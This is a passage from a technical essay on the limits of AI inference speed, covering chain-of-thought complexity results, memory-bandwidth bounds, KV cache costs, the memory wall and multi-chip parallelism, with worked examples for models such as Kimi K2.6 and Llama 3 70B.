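Writing out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, removes this limit because each new token starts another pass that can build on the earlier ones. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) starts from another result by Merrill and Sabharwal. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in *t* steps, some transformer can solve it by writing roughly *t* tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine needs roughly *t*<sup>2</sup> steps to reproduce a transformer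 that writes *t* tokens, because the transformer computes each token from all the earlier ones. Both statements assume that *t* is at least the length of the input. Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, including the P-complete ones.

Le and colleagues also proved that longer chains let transformers solve more problems, however long the chains already are. For example, transformers can solve some problems with about *n*<sup>1.01</sup> tokens that they can't solve with about *n*. This result doesn't depend on P and NC being different. It shows that suitable transformers exist, though not that training would find them.

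Reasoning tokens add serial depth, whereas adding filler tokens to the prompt makes a pass wider but hardly any deeper. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ceiling of a Task* that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed, small number of tokens. Training can still remove steps that don't depend on earlier ones, and a model with more layers can do more per token.

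Diffusion models such as DiffusionGemma run the network over the whole output many times, removing a little random noise each time. Liu and colleagues proved that these passes help less with serial problems than they appear to. If a diffusion model's network is in TC<sup>0</sup>, and the model can solve a problem with high probability when given unlimited denoising steps, then the problem itself is in TC<sup>0</sup>.

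The proof uses an earlier result about how fast diffusion converges. The sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *T* is the number of denoising steps and *d* is the number of dimensions in which valid answers can vary. If *d* stays the same as the problem grows, a fixed number of steps is enough to get the right answer more than half the time. A majority vote among many copies then makes the answer reliable, and a fixed number of constant-depth passes still has constant depth. In one language experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 32 and 1,024 denoising steps gave similar results.

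The theorem assumes an accurately trained denoiser and an answer whose dimension doesn't grow with the problem. Either assumption can fail for a model that writes out long solutions. A diffusion model that writes block after block gets more passes with each block. He and colleagues note that if the number of denoising steps grows with the input, the successive drafts serve as a chain of thought. The theory also allows constant-factor savings, such as DiffusionGemma's shorter critical path.

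### One long chain or many short ones

He and colleagues tested the depth limit by having models track an object through a sequence of rotations. There are 60 possible rotations, the same ones that leave an icosahedron looking unchanged, and the model has to name the result of applying all of them in order. For long random sequences, no constant-depth circuit can do better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. (This again rests on an unproved assumption, that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the class of circuits with logarithmic depth.)

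Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rotation were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing would give. Models that wrote no intermediate results could follow only about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

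Models that wrote down only every second or every fourth result also did no better than guessing. They probably failed to learn how to combine the rotations. The depth limit doesn't explain the failure, since combining two rotations needs only a constant number of steps.

Larger models often failed the task even with a chain. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When filler replaced its chain, it scored at most 3%. It did just as badly without a chain on similar tasks that a shallow circuit could solve, so limited depth can't be the only reason it failed without one.

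Removing the chain also hurts performance on ordinary mathematics. Four open models' scores fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. These losses show that the models rely on what they have written, but they don't show that the problems require chains of that length.

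Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) asked in *Let Me Think!* whether many short chains could replace one long one. In their task, a model is given a list of connections between points and must identify which of two target points is connected to a starting point. Suppose the connections form two separate paths of length *L*, and an algorithm can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. It can find the answer with *L* − 1 lookups, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time. A vote among any number of such short attempts is still right only half the time.

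Another theorem in the paper concerns a route with a series of junctions, where two paths lead from each junction to the next and one is twice as long as the other. An algorithm that explores outwards from the start can't tell in advance which path is shorter. With 400 junctions, the paper's formulas show that one sufficiently long exploration is right at least 99.9% of the time, while one half as long is right at most 50.0006% of the time. Reaching even two-thirds accuracy by majority vote would take over a billion of these shorter explorations.

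Both theorems approximate a chain of thought as a simple exploration of the graph. But experiments with a small transformer and with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed a similar pattern. Over part of the range of chain lengths, the models needed many more chains to reach the same accuracy when each chain was slightly shorter.

Neither the rotation task nor the connection task is inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition. Processors can reduce 128 rotations to one in seven rounds by merging neighbouring pairs. Parallel algorithms can also find connected points in a number of rounds proportional to log *n*. Voting does so badly because the separate chains never combine their intermediate results. If copies of a model divided up the sequence and merged their partial answers, they would need far fewer rounds than a single long chain.

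The evidence from standard benchmarks is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which longer chains beat majority voting on four sets of mathematics problems when both used the same number of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) also found an advantage for sequential reasoning at equal compute in models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 families. However, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that models gained little for the extra tokens they used to revise their own answers repeatedly, and the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained almost nothing. It also found that a group of models that read and debated each other's answers did better than a single model with room for a chain of 8,192 tokens, when both wrote the same total number of tokens. An earlier study by Tran and Kiela had found the opposite.

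Two methods that use the same amount of compute can also take different amounts of time. Eight chains of 1,000 tokens can run side by side and finish in about an eighth of the time that one chain of 8,000 tokens takes, though the longer chain may be worth the user's wait.

### Where the theory doesn't apply

P-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases as the problem grows without limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel algorithm might handle most cases that arise in practice. This objection doesn't apply to the rotation task, because random sequences are also hard. Nobody has shown the same for the mathematics benchmarks, where He and colleagues describe the limit as unknown.

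An approximate answer may also be good enough. A weather forecaster doesn't need the position of every molecule, and a planner can often look ahead a few moves and estimate the rest. The circuit game shows that approximation doesn't always help, but researchers designed the game for that purpose.

Training can also get around the limit by doing serial work in advance. Liu and colleagues note that a slow, sequential learning process might discover a good strategy and compress it into a network that applies it quickly. Something like this seems to happen as models get larger. Without their chains, the four models on MATH-500 still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. But the share of problems that depended on the chain stayed at 52% to 60% across model sizes.

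For problems outside P, the main obstacle is the total amount of computation. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Extra processors help, since they can check different groups at the same time, but even a million processors would cover only a tiny fraction of the groups. Parts of research may be like this, for example when a mathematician has many possible approaches to a proof and no way of knowing which will work.

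### Steps and seconds

All these results are about the number of steps. They don't specify how long a step takes, so they are equally compatible with speeds of 50 and 5,000 tokens per second.

Inherently serial problems limit what many minds working in parallel can achieve, but not how quickly a single mind can take each step, so they are not in themselves an obstacle to speed superintelligence. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that AI will need processors with higher clock rates that spend less time moving data, as well as more processors.

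## Reading a model's weights from memory

When a language model writes for a single user, the processor spends most of its time moving data. To produce each token, it multiplies the current vector by one weight matrix after another. A GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, has tens of megabytes of fast memory on the chip, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes. The weights therefore sit in separate memory chips, and the GPU has to fetch them again for every token.

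A GPU uses each weight it reads from memory for one multiplication and one addition, then doesn't need it again until the next token. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, so the GPU could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one weight, but it does only two with that weight.

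### The bandwidth bound

A pass can't finish before the GPU has read everything the pass needs, so

*time per pass ≥ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache) / memory bandwidth*

The active weights are the ones the model uses for the current token, and in some designs they are a small fraction of the total. The KV cache holds stored results for earlier tokens and adds little to the data read when the text is short. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the hardware can read per second. If several chips divide the model evenly, their bandwidths add up.

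*LLM inference speed of light* tests the bound on Mistral 7B, a small model, and an RTX 4090, a GPU made for gaming. With 16-bit weights, each token requires reading 14.2 GB, which takes at least 14.1 milliseconds at 1,008 GB per second. The measured time was 15.4 milliseconds. With 8-bit weights, the bound fell to 7.0 milliseconds and the measured time to 7.8. The number of multiplications was the same in both cases, so the reading determined the speed.

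Larger systems often fall well short of the bound, and getting near it takes very good software. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated that an H100 should need 146 microseconds for one multiplication by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. The multiplication took 736, partly because starting each operation takes time and partly because the data didn't arrive early enough. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares published benchmarks with similar calculations and finds that most systems reach 20 to 50% of the theoretical performance.

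### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Engineers describe the balance between arithmetic and reading by a program's arithmetic intensity, *I*, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. The roofline model then gives the most arithmetic a chip can deliver:

*operations per second ≤ min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × I)*

On a graph, this limit rises in a straight line as *I* increases and then goes flat. The corner is where *I* equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth, or 590 for the H100 with 8-bit numbers. A program is memory-bound to the left of the corner and compute-bound to the right.

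Writing for one user with 8-bit weights has an intensity of about 2 operations per byte. At that intensity, the H100 can do at most 6.7 trillion operations a second, a third of one percent of its peak. A chip with twice the peak but the same memory bandwidth would be no faster. When the model reads a thousand-token prompt, the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for all thousand tokens. This raises the intensity to about 2,000, well past the point where memory bandwidth stops being the limit. The model writes more slowly than it reads on the same hardware because writing has both a lower intensity and a longer critical path.

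### What batching does

The GPU can use its idle arithmetic circuits to serve other users. If 64 users are waiting for their next token, it can fetch a matrix once and multiply 64 vectors by it. The number of requests processed together in one pass is the batch size. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that matrix multiplications on an H100 with 8-bit weights become compute-bound at a batch size of about 295.

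An example on the same page uses Llama 3 70B, with about 69 GB of 8-bit weights, on two H100s. Each conversation averages 1,536 tokens, which adds a quarter of a gigabyte of KV cache. The table extends the example to other batch sizes.

| Conversations in the batch | Data read per pass | Minimum time per pass | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 GB | 10.4 milliseconds | 96 | 96 |
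| 16 | 73 GB | 10.9 milliseconds | 91 | 1,460 |
| 64 | 85 GB | 12.7 milliseconds | 78 | 5,020 |
| 256 | 134 GB | 20 milliseconds | 50 | 12,800 |

Going from one conversation to 64 multiplies the total output by 52, but each user gets tokens about a fifth more slowly. A single chain of thought gains nothing from the spare arithmetic, because the input to its next pass doesn't exist yet. (Software that guesses several tokens ahead can get around this to some extent.)

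Batching also explains why providers rarely sell the highest speed their hardware could reach. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips can run Llama 3 70B at 2,059 tokens per second for one user. Serving enough users at once to lower this to 1,913 tokens per second each produces nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same energy. A customer who wanted the last 7% of speed would have to pay for almost all the power, because no other users would share the cost. Filling the memory with conversations would raise the total output much further, but each user would get only about 42 tokens per second.

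### A model with a trillion weights

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In most of their layers, the feed-forward part consists of many separate networks, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. One example is Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Most layers use 8 of 384 experts per token, plus one that is always active.

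K2.6 comes with 4-bit weights, or half a byte each, so the active weights take up 16 GB and the whole model about 500 GB. The eight GPUs in NVIDIA's DGX B200 server have 1,440 GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second. Four of these GPUs could hold the model, and their combined rated bandwidth is 32 TB per second. At a slightly more realistic 30 TB per second, reading 16 GB takes 0.53 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 1,900 tokens per second, or about 360 times human reading speed.

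The arithmetic would take less than 1% as long as reading the weights. Each token requires two operations on each of 32 billion weights, or 64 billion operations. NVIDIA (2024) lists 72 thousand trillion operations per second for the full server with 8-bit numbers, so four GPUs would need about 2 microseconds. Datasheets usually double the rate by assuming that half the numbers are zeros, so the actual time may be closer to 4 microseconds.

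The ceiling of 1,900 is somewhat too high. It assumes that every active weight takes exactly 4 bits, but 4-bit formats often need about 4.5 bits per weight, including scaling factors. It also assumes that each expert is split evenly across the GPUs. If one GPU held all the experts that a token needed, the other three would have none of them to read.

Batching slows a mixture of experts much more than it slows Llama, because different tokens need different experts. If the experts for 64 conversations were chosen at random, the batch would use about three quarters of the model's experts. Each pass would then read over 370 GB and take more than 12 milliseconds, so each user would get about 80 tokens per second. Real services run closer to this speed than to 1,900 tokens per second. In May 2026 the fastest GPU-based service for K2.6 generated roughly 146 tokens per second, judging by a comparison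 published by Cerebras (2026), a rival chip maker. Delays between chips probably account for some of the gap too.

The bound also shows how much bandwidth an AI would need to reach the higher speeds claimed for speed superintelligence. Writing 53,000 tokens per second, or ten thousand times reading speed, would require reading K2.6's active weights at about 850 TB per second, the combined bandwidth of 106 B200s. A million times reading speed would require the bandwidth of more than 10,000 B200s. Companies already own far more GPUs than that. The difficulty is getting thousands of chips to work on the same token, because they would have to exchange results within every layer in far less than a microsecond.

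### The cost of a long context

In every layer, the software stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, so that attention doesn't have to recompute them on every pass. The model compares the new token with the key and takes information from the value. These vectors make up the KV cache, which the GPU rereads in full for every new token.

Attention makes many comparisons side by side, in units called heads. The cache takes up

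*2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number*

In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers has 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes 328 KB per token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a cache size of 43 GB at 128,000 tokens, compared with 140 GB for the 16-bit weights. In older designs such as GPT-3, every head keeps its own keys and values. GPT-3's cache would take 618 GB at that length, if the model could accept such a long text, compared with 350 GB for its weights.

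K2.6 has a much smaller cache. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) lists its architecture as DeepSeek-V3, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one vector of 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and 16-bit numbers, the cache takes 70 KB per token. On the same four GPUs, the ceiling falls as follows.

| Tokens in context | KV cache | Data read per pass | Minimum time per pass | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
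|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 GB | 16.1 GB | 0.54 milliseconds | 1,870 |
| 32,768 | 2.3 GB | 18.3 GB | 0.61 milliseconds | 1,640 |
| 131,072 | 9.2 GB | 25.2 GB | 0.84 milliseconds | 1,190 |
| 262,144 | 18.4 GB | 34.4 GB | 1.15 milliseconds | 870 |

At the longest text K2.6 accepts, the cache is bigger than the active weights, and the ceiling on speed is less than half its starting value. A chain of thought therefore slows as it grows. If K2.6 filled its entire context with its own reasoning, it would need at least 3 minutes and 40 seconds, compared with 2 minutes and 20 seconds if reading the cache took no time.

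Batching doesn't spread out the work of reading the cache, because each conversation has its own. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) proves that as texts get longer, the arithmetic intensity of a pass (operations per byte read from memory) approaches 2*g*/*w* regardless of batch size, where *g* is the number of heads that share each key and value, and *w* is the number of bytes per stored number. For Llama 3 405B, with 16 heads sharing each key and 8-bit numbers, the limit is 32 operations per byte. Davies and colleagues get the same figure for Llama and 512 for DeepSeek-V3. A chip like the B200 needs about 560 to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so DeepSeek-V3 comes close with its compressed cache, while Llama falls far short. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, and finds that their limit is 5 to 22 times too low to keep the tested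 GPUs busy.

The time a GPU takes to read the cache also depends heavily on software. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) compares three ways of computing attention over 128,000 tokens on an A100, which used 5%, 12% and 78% of the available bandwidth. Shrinking the cache may therefore save less time than the bound suggests. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) cut the data read per pass by 3.7%, but the pass became only about 1% faster.

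Some newer models keep a growing cache in only a few of their layers. The other layers compress the history into a state of fixed size, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Moonshot's later Kimi K3 does this in 69 of its 93 layers, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. But K3 also has 104 billion active weights, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits, so even with no cache it reads more per token than K2.6 does with its context full. Its 2.8 trillion weights need at least eight B200s. Eight would have twice the bandwidth of the four in the example, but would still limit K3 to about 1,150 tokens per second.

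### The memory wall

For decades, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee called the "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in fast memory nearby and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, the fetches alone average more than one cycle per operation, and a faster processor doesn't help.

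Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that, over 20 years, the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 1.6 every two years. In total, the arithmetic rate grew about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold. A program limited by memory bandwidth throughout would have become only about 100 times faster.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, expect the gap to keep growing. They report that NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Today's AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. One stack could deliver 128 GB per second in 2013 and 2,048 GB per second in 2026, doubling about every three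 years. At that pace, raising K2.6's ceiling from 1,900 to 53,000 tokens per second with the same number of stacks would take about 16 years.

Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per gigabyte, and per unit of bandwidth, rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became much cheaper. They argue that designers should put more effort into memory and faster links between chips, since no one had yet designed a GPU or Google TPU only for running language models.

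Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA add that bandwidth eventually stops being the main limit. In their model, doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of current HBM makes a single user's tokens arrive much faster, but further increases help less and less because the delays between chips stay the same. They conclude that hardware can reach more than 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. Their estimate is too pessimistic for DeepSeek-V3 because they assume that every pass reads all of the model's weights. That is roughly true for a large batch, but a single user's token needs only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer.

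### Speed or capacity

Memory can be much faster than HBM if it is on the processor chip. SRAM, the usual kind of on-chip memory, sits beside the arithmetic circuits, so the chip can read from thousands of places at once over very short wires, while data from HBM has to enter through connections along the chip's edge. But SRAM usually needs six transistors to store a bit, while the DRAM in an HBM stack needs one transistor and a capacitor. SRAM also takes up space that could hold more arithmetic circuits.

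Davies and colleagues compared five hypothetical chips, based on existing or expected technology. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Memory | Bandwidth per chip | Capacity per chip | Time to read all of it once | Chips needed for K2.6's 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current HBM | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | 24 milliseconds | 6 |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | 11 milliseconds | 3 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | 1.2 milliseconds | 14 |
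| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | 4 microseconds | 977 |
| SRAM on a whole silicon wafer | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 5 microseconds | 46 |

An SRAM chip can read its entire contents thousands of times faster than an HBM chip, mainly because it holds so little. Running K2.6 from SRAM would take nearly a thousand ordinary chips or dozens of wafers, an expense that makes sense only if somebody is willing to pay for speed. Davies and colleagues found SRAM nearly ten times less cost-effective than DRAM for serving a small model slowly to many users.

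Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient. Cerebras and another chip maker, Groq, were founded on SRAM-based designs about a decade ago, but language models became too large for the chips' SRAM, and both companies later added external DRAM. Ma and Patterson propose high-bandwidth flash as one alternative. A stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and read it at about the same rate. This would let fewer chips hold a large model, but the bandwidth bound for each stack would stay the same.

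Cerebras has nevertheless served a trillion-weight model, K2.6, from SRAM by spreading its weights over several wafers. The company Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on this system, or about a millisecond per token. At the wafer bandwidth in the table, reading 16 GB would take 7 microseconds, so the system probably spends nearly all of that millisecond on something other than reading weights.

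## Splitting a model across many chips

The chips spend some of the remaining time passing results to each other. The way engineers divide the model determines how long this takes, and whether adding chips makes a single conversation faster or only lets the system handle more conversations at once.

### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

In tensor parallelism, every chip works on every layer. Engineers cut each weight matrix into pieces and give each chip one piece, so eight chips can read and multiply a matrix in about an eighth of the time. Attention is easy to split because its heads work independently, and the servers in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) divide the heads evenly among their chips. But each chip ends up with only a partial result, so the chips have to exchange their results and add them up before the next step can start. This exchange, called an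 all-reduce, usually happens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few whole layers, runs them, and sends the resulting vector to the next chip. This takes far less communication, but a token still has to pass through all the layers in turn, and only one chip works on it at a time. The other chips can work on other conversations.

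Suppose a model has 80 layers, a single chip needs 100 microseconds for each, and any exchange between chips takes 2 microseconds. Leaving batching aside, eight chips could run it in two ways:

| Arrangement | Time per pass | Conversations in progress | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 8.0 milliseconds | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Eight chips, pipeline | 8.0 milliseconds | 8 | 125 | 1,000 |
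| Eight chips, tensor | 1.3 milliseconds | 1 | 760 | 760 |

The pipeline produces more text in total, but only tensor parallelism makes a single chain of thought faster.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) argues that GPUs seldom run short enough of memory to justify a pipeline. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 GB of memory once, so if a model reads all its weights for every token, a service faster than 41 tokens per second can't use the whole memory.

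Pipelines are much more useful for chips with small, very fast memories. Groq's chip has only about 230 MB of SRAM, but reads it at up to 80 TB per second. A long pipeline of these chips can hold an entire model in SRAM, which shortens the pass because every layer runs at SRAM speed. Each chip had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two to three times faster than the best GPU service in 2024.

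### Tiling a matrix multiplication

In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how quickly a model could complete one pass if engineers could split it across any number of GPUs. He treated the pass as a series of *L* matrix multiplications and cut each matrix into square tiles, one per GPU.

For example, four A100s can share a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix if each holds a 2,048 × 2,048 tile. Two of them receive the first half of the input vector and two receive the second half. Each half of the output is the sum of two partial results. With a batch of 256 tokens, the multiplication takes about 25 microseconds on one A100 and about 6 on four.

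Smaller tiles make the multiplication faster still, but at some point the GPUs spend more time moving data than calculating. Let *m* be the width of a tile, *b* the batch size, *C* the GPU's arithmetic rate, *M* its memory bandwidth and *B* its network bandwidth. With 16-bit numbers, each GPU sends and receives 4*mb* bytes, moves 4*mb* + 2*m*<sup>2</sup> bytes to and from memory, and performs 2*m*<sup>2</sup>*b* operations. If all three happen at once, the slowest sets the time:

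*time per multiplication = max(4mb/B, (4mb + 2m<sup>2</sup>)/M, 2m<sup>2</sup>b/C)*

When memory is the bottleneck, the smallest tile that keeps the arithmetic circuits busy has *m* = *b* = 3*C*/*M*, and the multiplication takes 54*C*<sup>2</sup>/*M*<sup>3</sup>. With *R* for the ratio *C*/*M*, and leaving out the constant, the time for a whole pass is proportional to

*L × R<sup>3</sup> / C*

The width of the model doesn't appear in this formula. A wider model needs more GPUs, but not more time.

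Engineers can make each pass faster still if they let the arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time. Dividing both the tile width and the batch size by *k* reduces the data each GPU moves by a factor of *k*<sup>2</sup>, and the time per pass falls by the same factor. The arithmetic falls by a factor of *k*<sup>3</sup>, so it fills only 1/*k* of the time. The same GPUs then serve 1/*k*<sup>3</sup> as many conversations.

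Steinhardt applied the full version of the formula to a cluster of A100s, each of which can perform 312 trillion operations and read 2 TB from memory per second. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the cluster could do a matrix multiplication every 0.7 microseconds. If a fast network were the only limit, it could do one every 1.2 microseconds. But real programs use only 30 to 50% of a GPU's capacity, and communication adds a delay of about 1.5 microseconds, so Steinhardt estimated 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, needs 160 of these in a row, so a pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds. At that rate it would process 1,400 tokens per second, about 270 times human reading speed.

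The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Engineers divide the work by tiling. A better method would make the pass faster.
- With a large enough batch, every slow operation does plenty of arithmetic for each byte it moves. Steinhardt acknowledged that this is partly false, because attention over long texts does not.
- The bottleneck is always arithmetic, memory bandwidth or the network bandwidth of a single machine. It is never the chip's cache, the links between GPUs in one machine, or the routing of data across the cluster.

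A follow-up forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), estimates how much tiling would speed up GPT-3. The model's largest matrix would occupy 576 A100s, or 72 machines. Ideally they would be 72 times faster than one machine, but the estimated speedup after overheads is about 30 times.

The formula also implies that a GPU with more arithmetic capacity can be slower at full utilisation, because it needs bigger tiles to stay busy. By the forecast's figures, an H100 at full utilisation is 12 times slower than an A100. That comparison uses the H100's 8-bit arithmetic rate. With the 16-bit rate, it is about three times slower. An operator who cares about speed can use smaller tiles and leave the extra capacity unused.

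### The latency floor

Smaller tiles don't reduce the communication delay. In the A100 example, this delay takes up 1.5 of the roughly 4.5 microseconds per multiplication. With *k* = 2, the other 3 microseconds shrink to 0.75, so the multiplication becomes twice as fast instead of four times. With *k* = 5 it becomes 2.8 times as fast instead of 25, and no value of *k* can make it more than three times as fast.

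Most of the delay is a fixed overhead from starting the exchange and getting the data from one chip's memory to another's. The amount of data matters little, since a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 16 KB, which a link carrying 450 GB per second can transfer in under 40 nanoseconds. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) also finds that this overhead accounts for most of the communication time when batches are small.

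Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, calculated from measurements of the individual steps that an all-reduce on Nvidia's GB200 takes at least 1.404 microseconds. Loading the data from the sender's cache takes 0.306 microseconds, storing it in the other GPU's cache takes 0.792, and loading it from there takes another 0.306. Adding GPUs doesn't change this minimum, since in the ideal case they all send at the same time.

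Real exchanges take longer than the minimum. On four GPUs, a standard method in Nvidia's communication library averaged 11.0 microseconds for small messages. Shen and colleagues reduced this to 2.37 microseconds, largely by removing barriers, points where every GPU waits for a signal from all the others. In their version, the receiving GPU keeps checking its own memory until the data arrives. Their method shortened the time per token for Llama 3.1 70B by 8.7%. Their fastest exchanges came within 7% of the minimum on two GPUs, but took about 70% longer than the minimum on 64.

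Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 160 all-reduces per pass. At 1.404 microseconds each, they take 225 microseconds, which caps the model at about 4,400 tokens per second even if reading the weights takes no time. At the speed Shen and colleagues reached on 64 GPUs, the cap is about 2,600.

Davies and colleagues predicted a similar limit. They calculated that 128 chips would run Llama 3 70B at 2,059 tokens per second, only about four times as fast as 8 chips, which would reach 486. They assumed three exchanges per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each in larger systems, which would take up about three quarters of the time per token on 128 chips. Even with unlimited chips, these delays would keep the speed below 2,800 tokens per second. For the larger Llama 3 405B on current HBM, however, they found that 128 chips with slow exchanges would beat 8 chips with fast ones, because the extra memory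 bandwidth would save more time than the slower exchanges added.

Communication is only part of the overhead. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 GPU and then on eight. The time per token fell from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, whereas a perfect eightfold speedup would have cut it to 0.34. All-reduces took 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds, so removing them would still leave about 1 millisecond. Much of the remaining overhead came from poor use of memory bandwidth and delays within each chip. Taneja and colleagues got 18.6% more tokens per second with faster exchanges, in which each GPU fetches the others' results without waiting for confirmation that they are ready, then checks them and fetches them again if necessary.

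Exchanges between chips take a smaller share of the time on slower systems. In a workload that *flash-comm* (2026) describes, they took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per pass, or 11%.

### Speed against cost

Erdil's model of inference economics combines these delays with the time for reading and arithmetic, then asks what each speed costs. In its basic form,

*time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + max(reading time, arithmetic time)*

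More GPUs shorten the second term but lengthen the first. Erdil's simple version has GPUs pass results around a ring, with about √*N* of the *N* GPUs taking part in each exchange, so that an exchange takes about 2 × (√*N* − 1) microseconds. It assumes four exchanges per layer, because large groups of GPUs cut the matrices both lengthwise and crosswise. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s, the formula gives these times:

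| GPUs | Exchanges | Reading weights | Total per token | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 milliseconds | 21.2 milliseconds | 21.5 milliseconds | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 milliseconds | 5.3 milliseconds | 6.5 milliseconds | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds | 4.3 milliseconds | 235 |
| 64 | 4.5 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds | 5.1 milliseconds | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds | 9.8 milliseconds | 102 |

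Splitting the model across more than 26 GPUs slows it down, even with an unlimited budget. Erdil says this growing delay is why passes can't keep getting *k*<sup>2</sup> times faster.

When a model is split across chips to run as fast as possible, exchanges between chips take up about 60% of the time per token for Llama 3 70B and approach two thirds for larger models. Doubling the memory bandwidth would reduce the minimum time per token by only about 20%, while halving the communication delay would reduce it by about 37%. The number of layers also affects the minimum time more than their width does, because each layer adds more exchanges.

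In a more detailed version of the model, the top speed for Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights is 105 tokens per second on V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, and 152 on H100s. The top speed rose only 45%, although memory bandwidth more than tripled.

The cost of a token in GPU time is the time per token multiplied by the number of GPUs and divided by the batch size. At $2 an hour per H100, Erdil estimates that an efficient service for Llama 3.1 405B would use 8 GPUs with a batch of 58. It would give each user 61 tokens per second at $1.31 per million tokens. The maximum is 122 tokens per second on 48 GPUs, which would cost about $220 per million tokens if they served only one user. (Both speeds assume that a small model helps by guessing tokens in advance.)

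A provider could share the faster system among several users, but fewer than the slow one. In the simple version of the model, which assumes unlimited network bandwidth, the fastest setting costs only about three times the minimum. In reality, a larger batch means more data in every exchange, so a fast service has to keep its batches small. Erdil found that prices in 2024 made sense if customers valued tokens roughly in proportion to the cube of their speed, which means they would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

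Erdil's speed limits depend on the communication software of the time. His detailed model adds a fixed 6.8 microseconds to every exchange between chips, far more than Shen and colleagues needed in 2026. If 64 H100s could exchange data as quickly as 64 GB200s, and used only two exchanges per layer, the simple formula would give about 950 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B instead of 194.

### Steinhardt's forecast and the speeds of 2026

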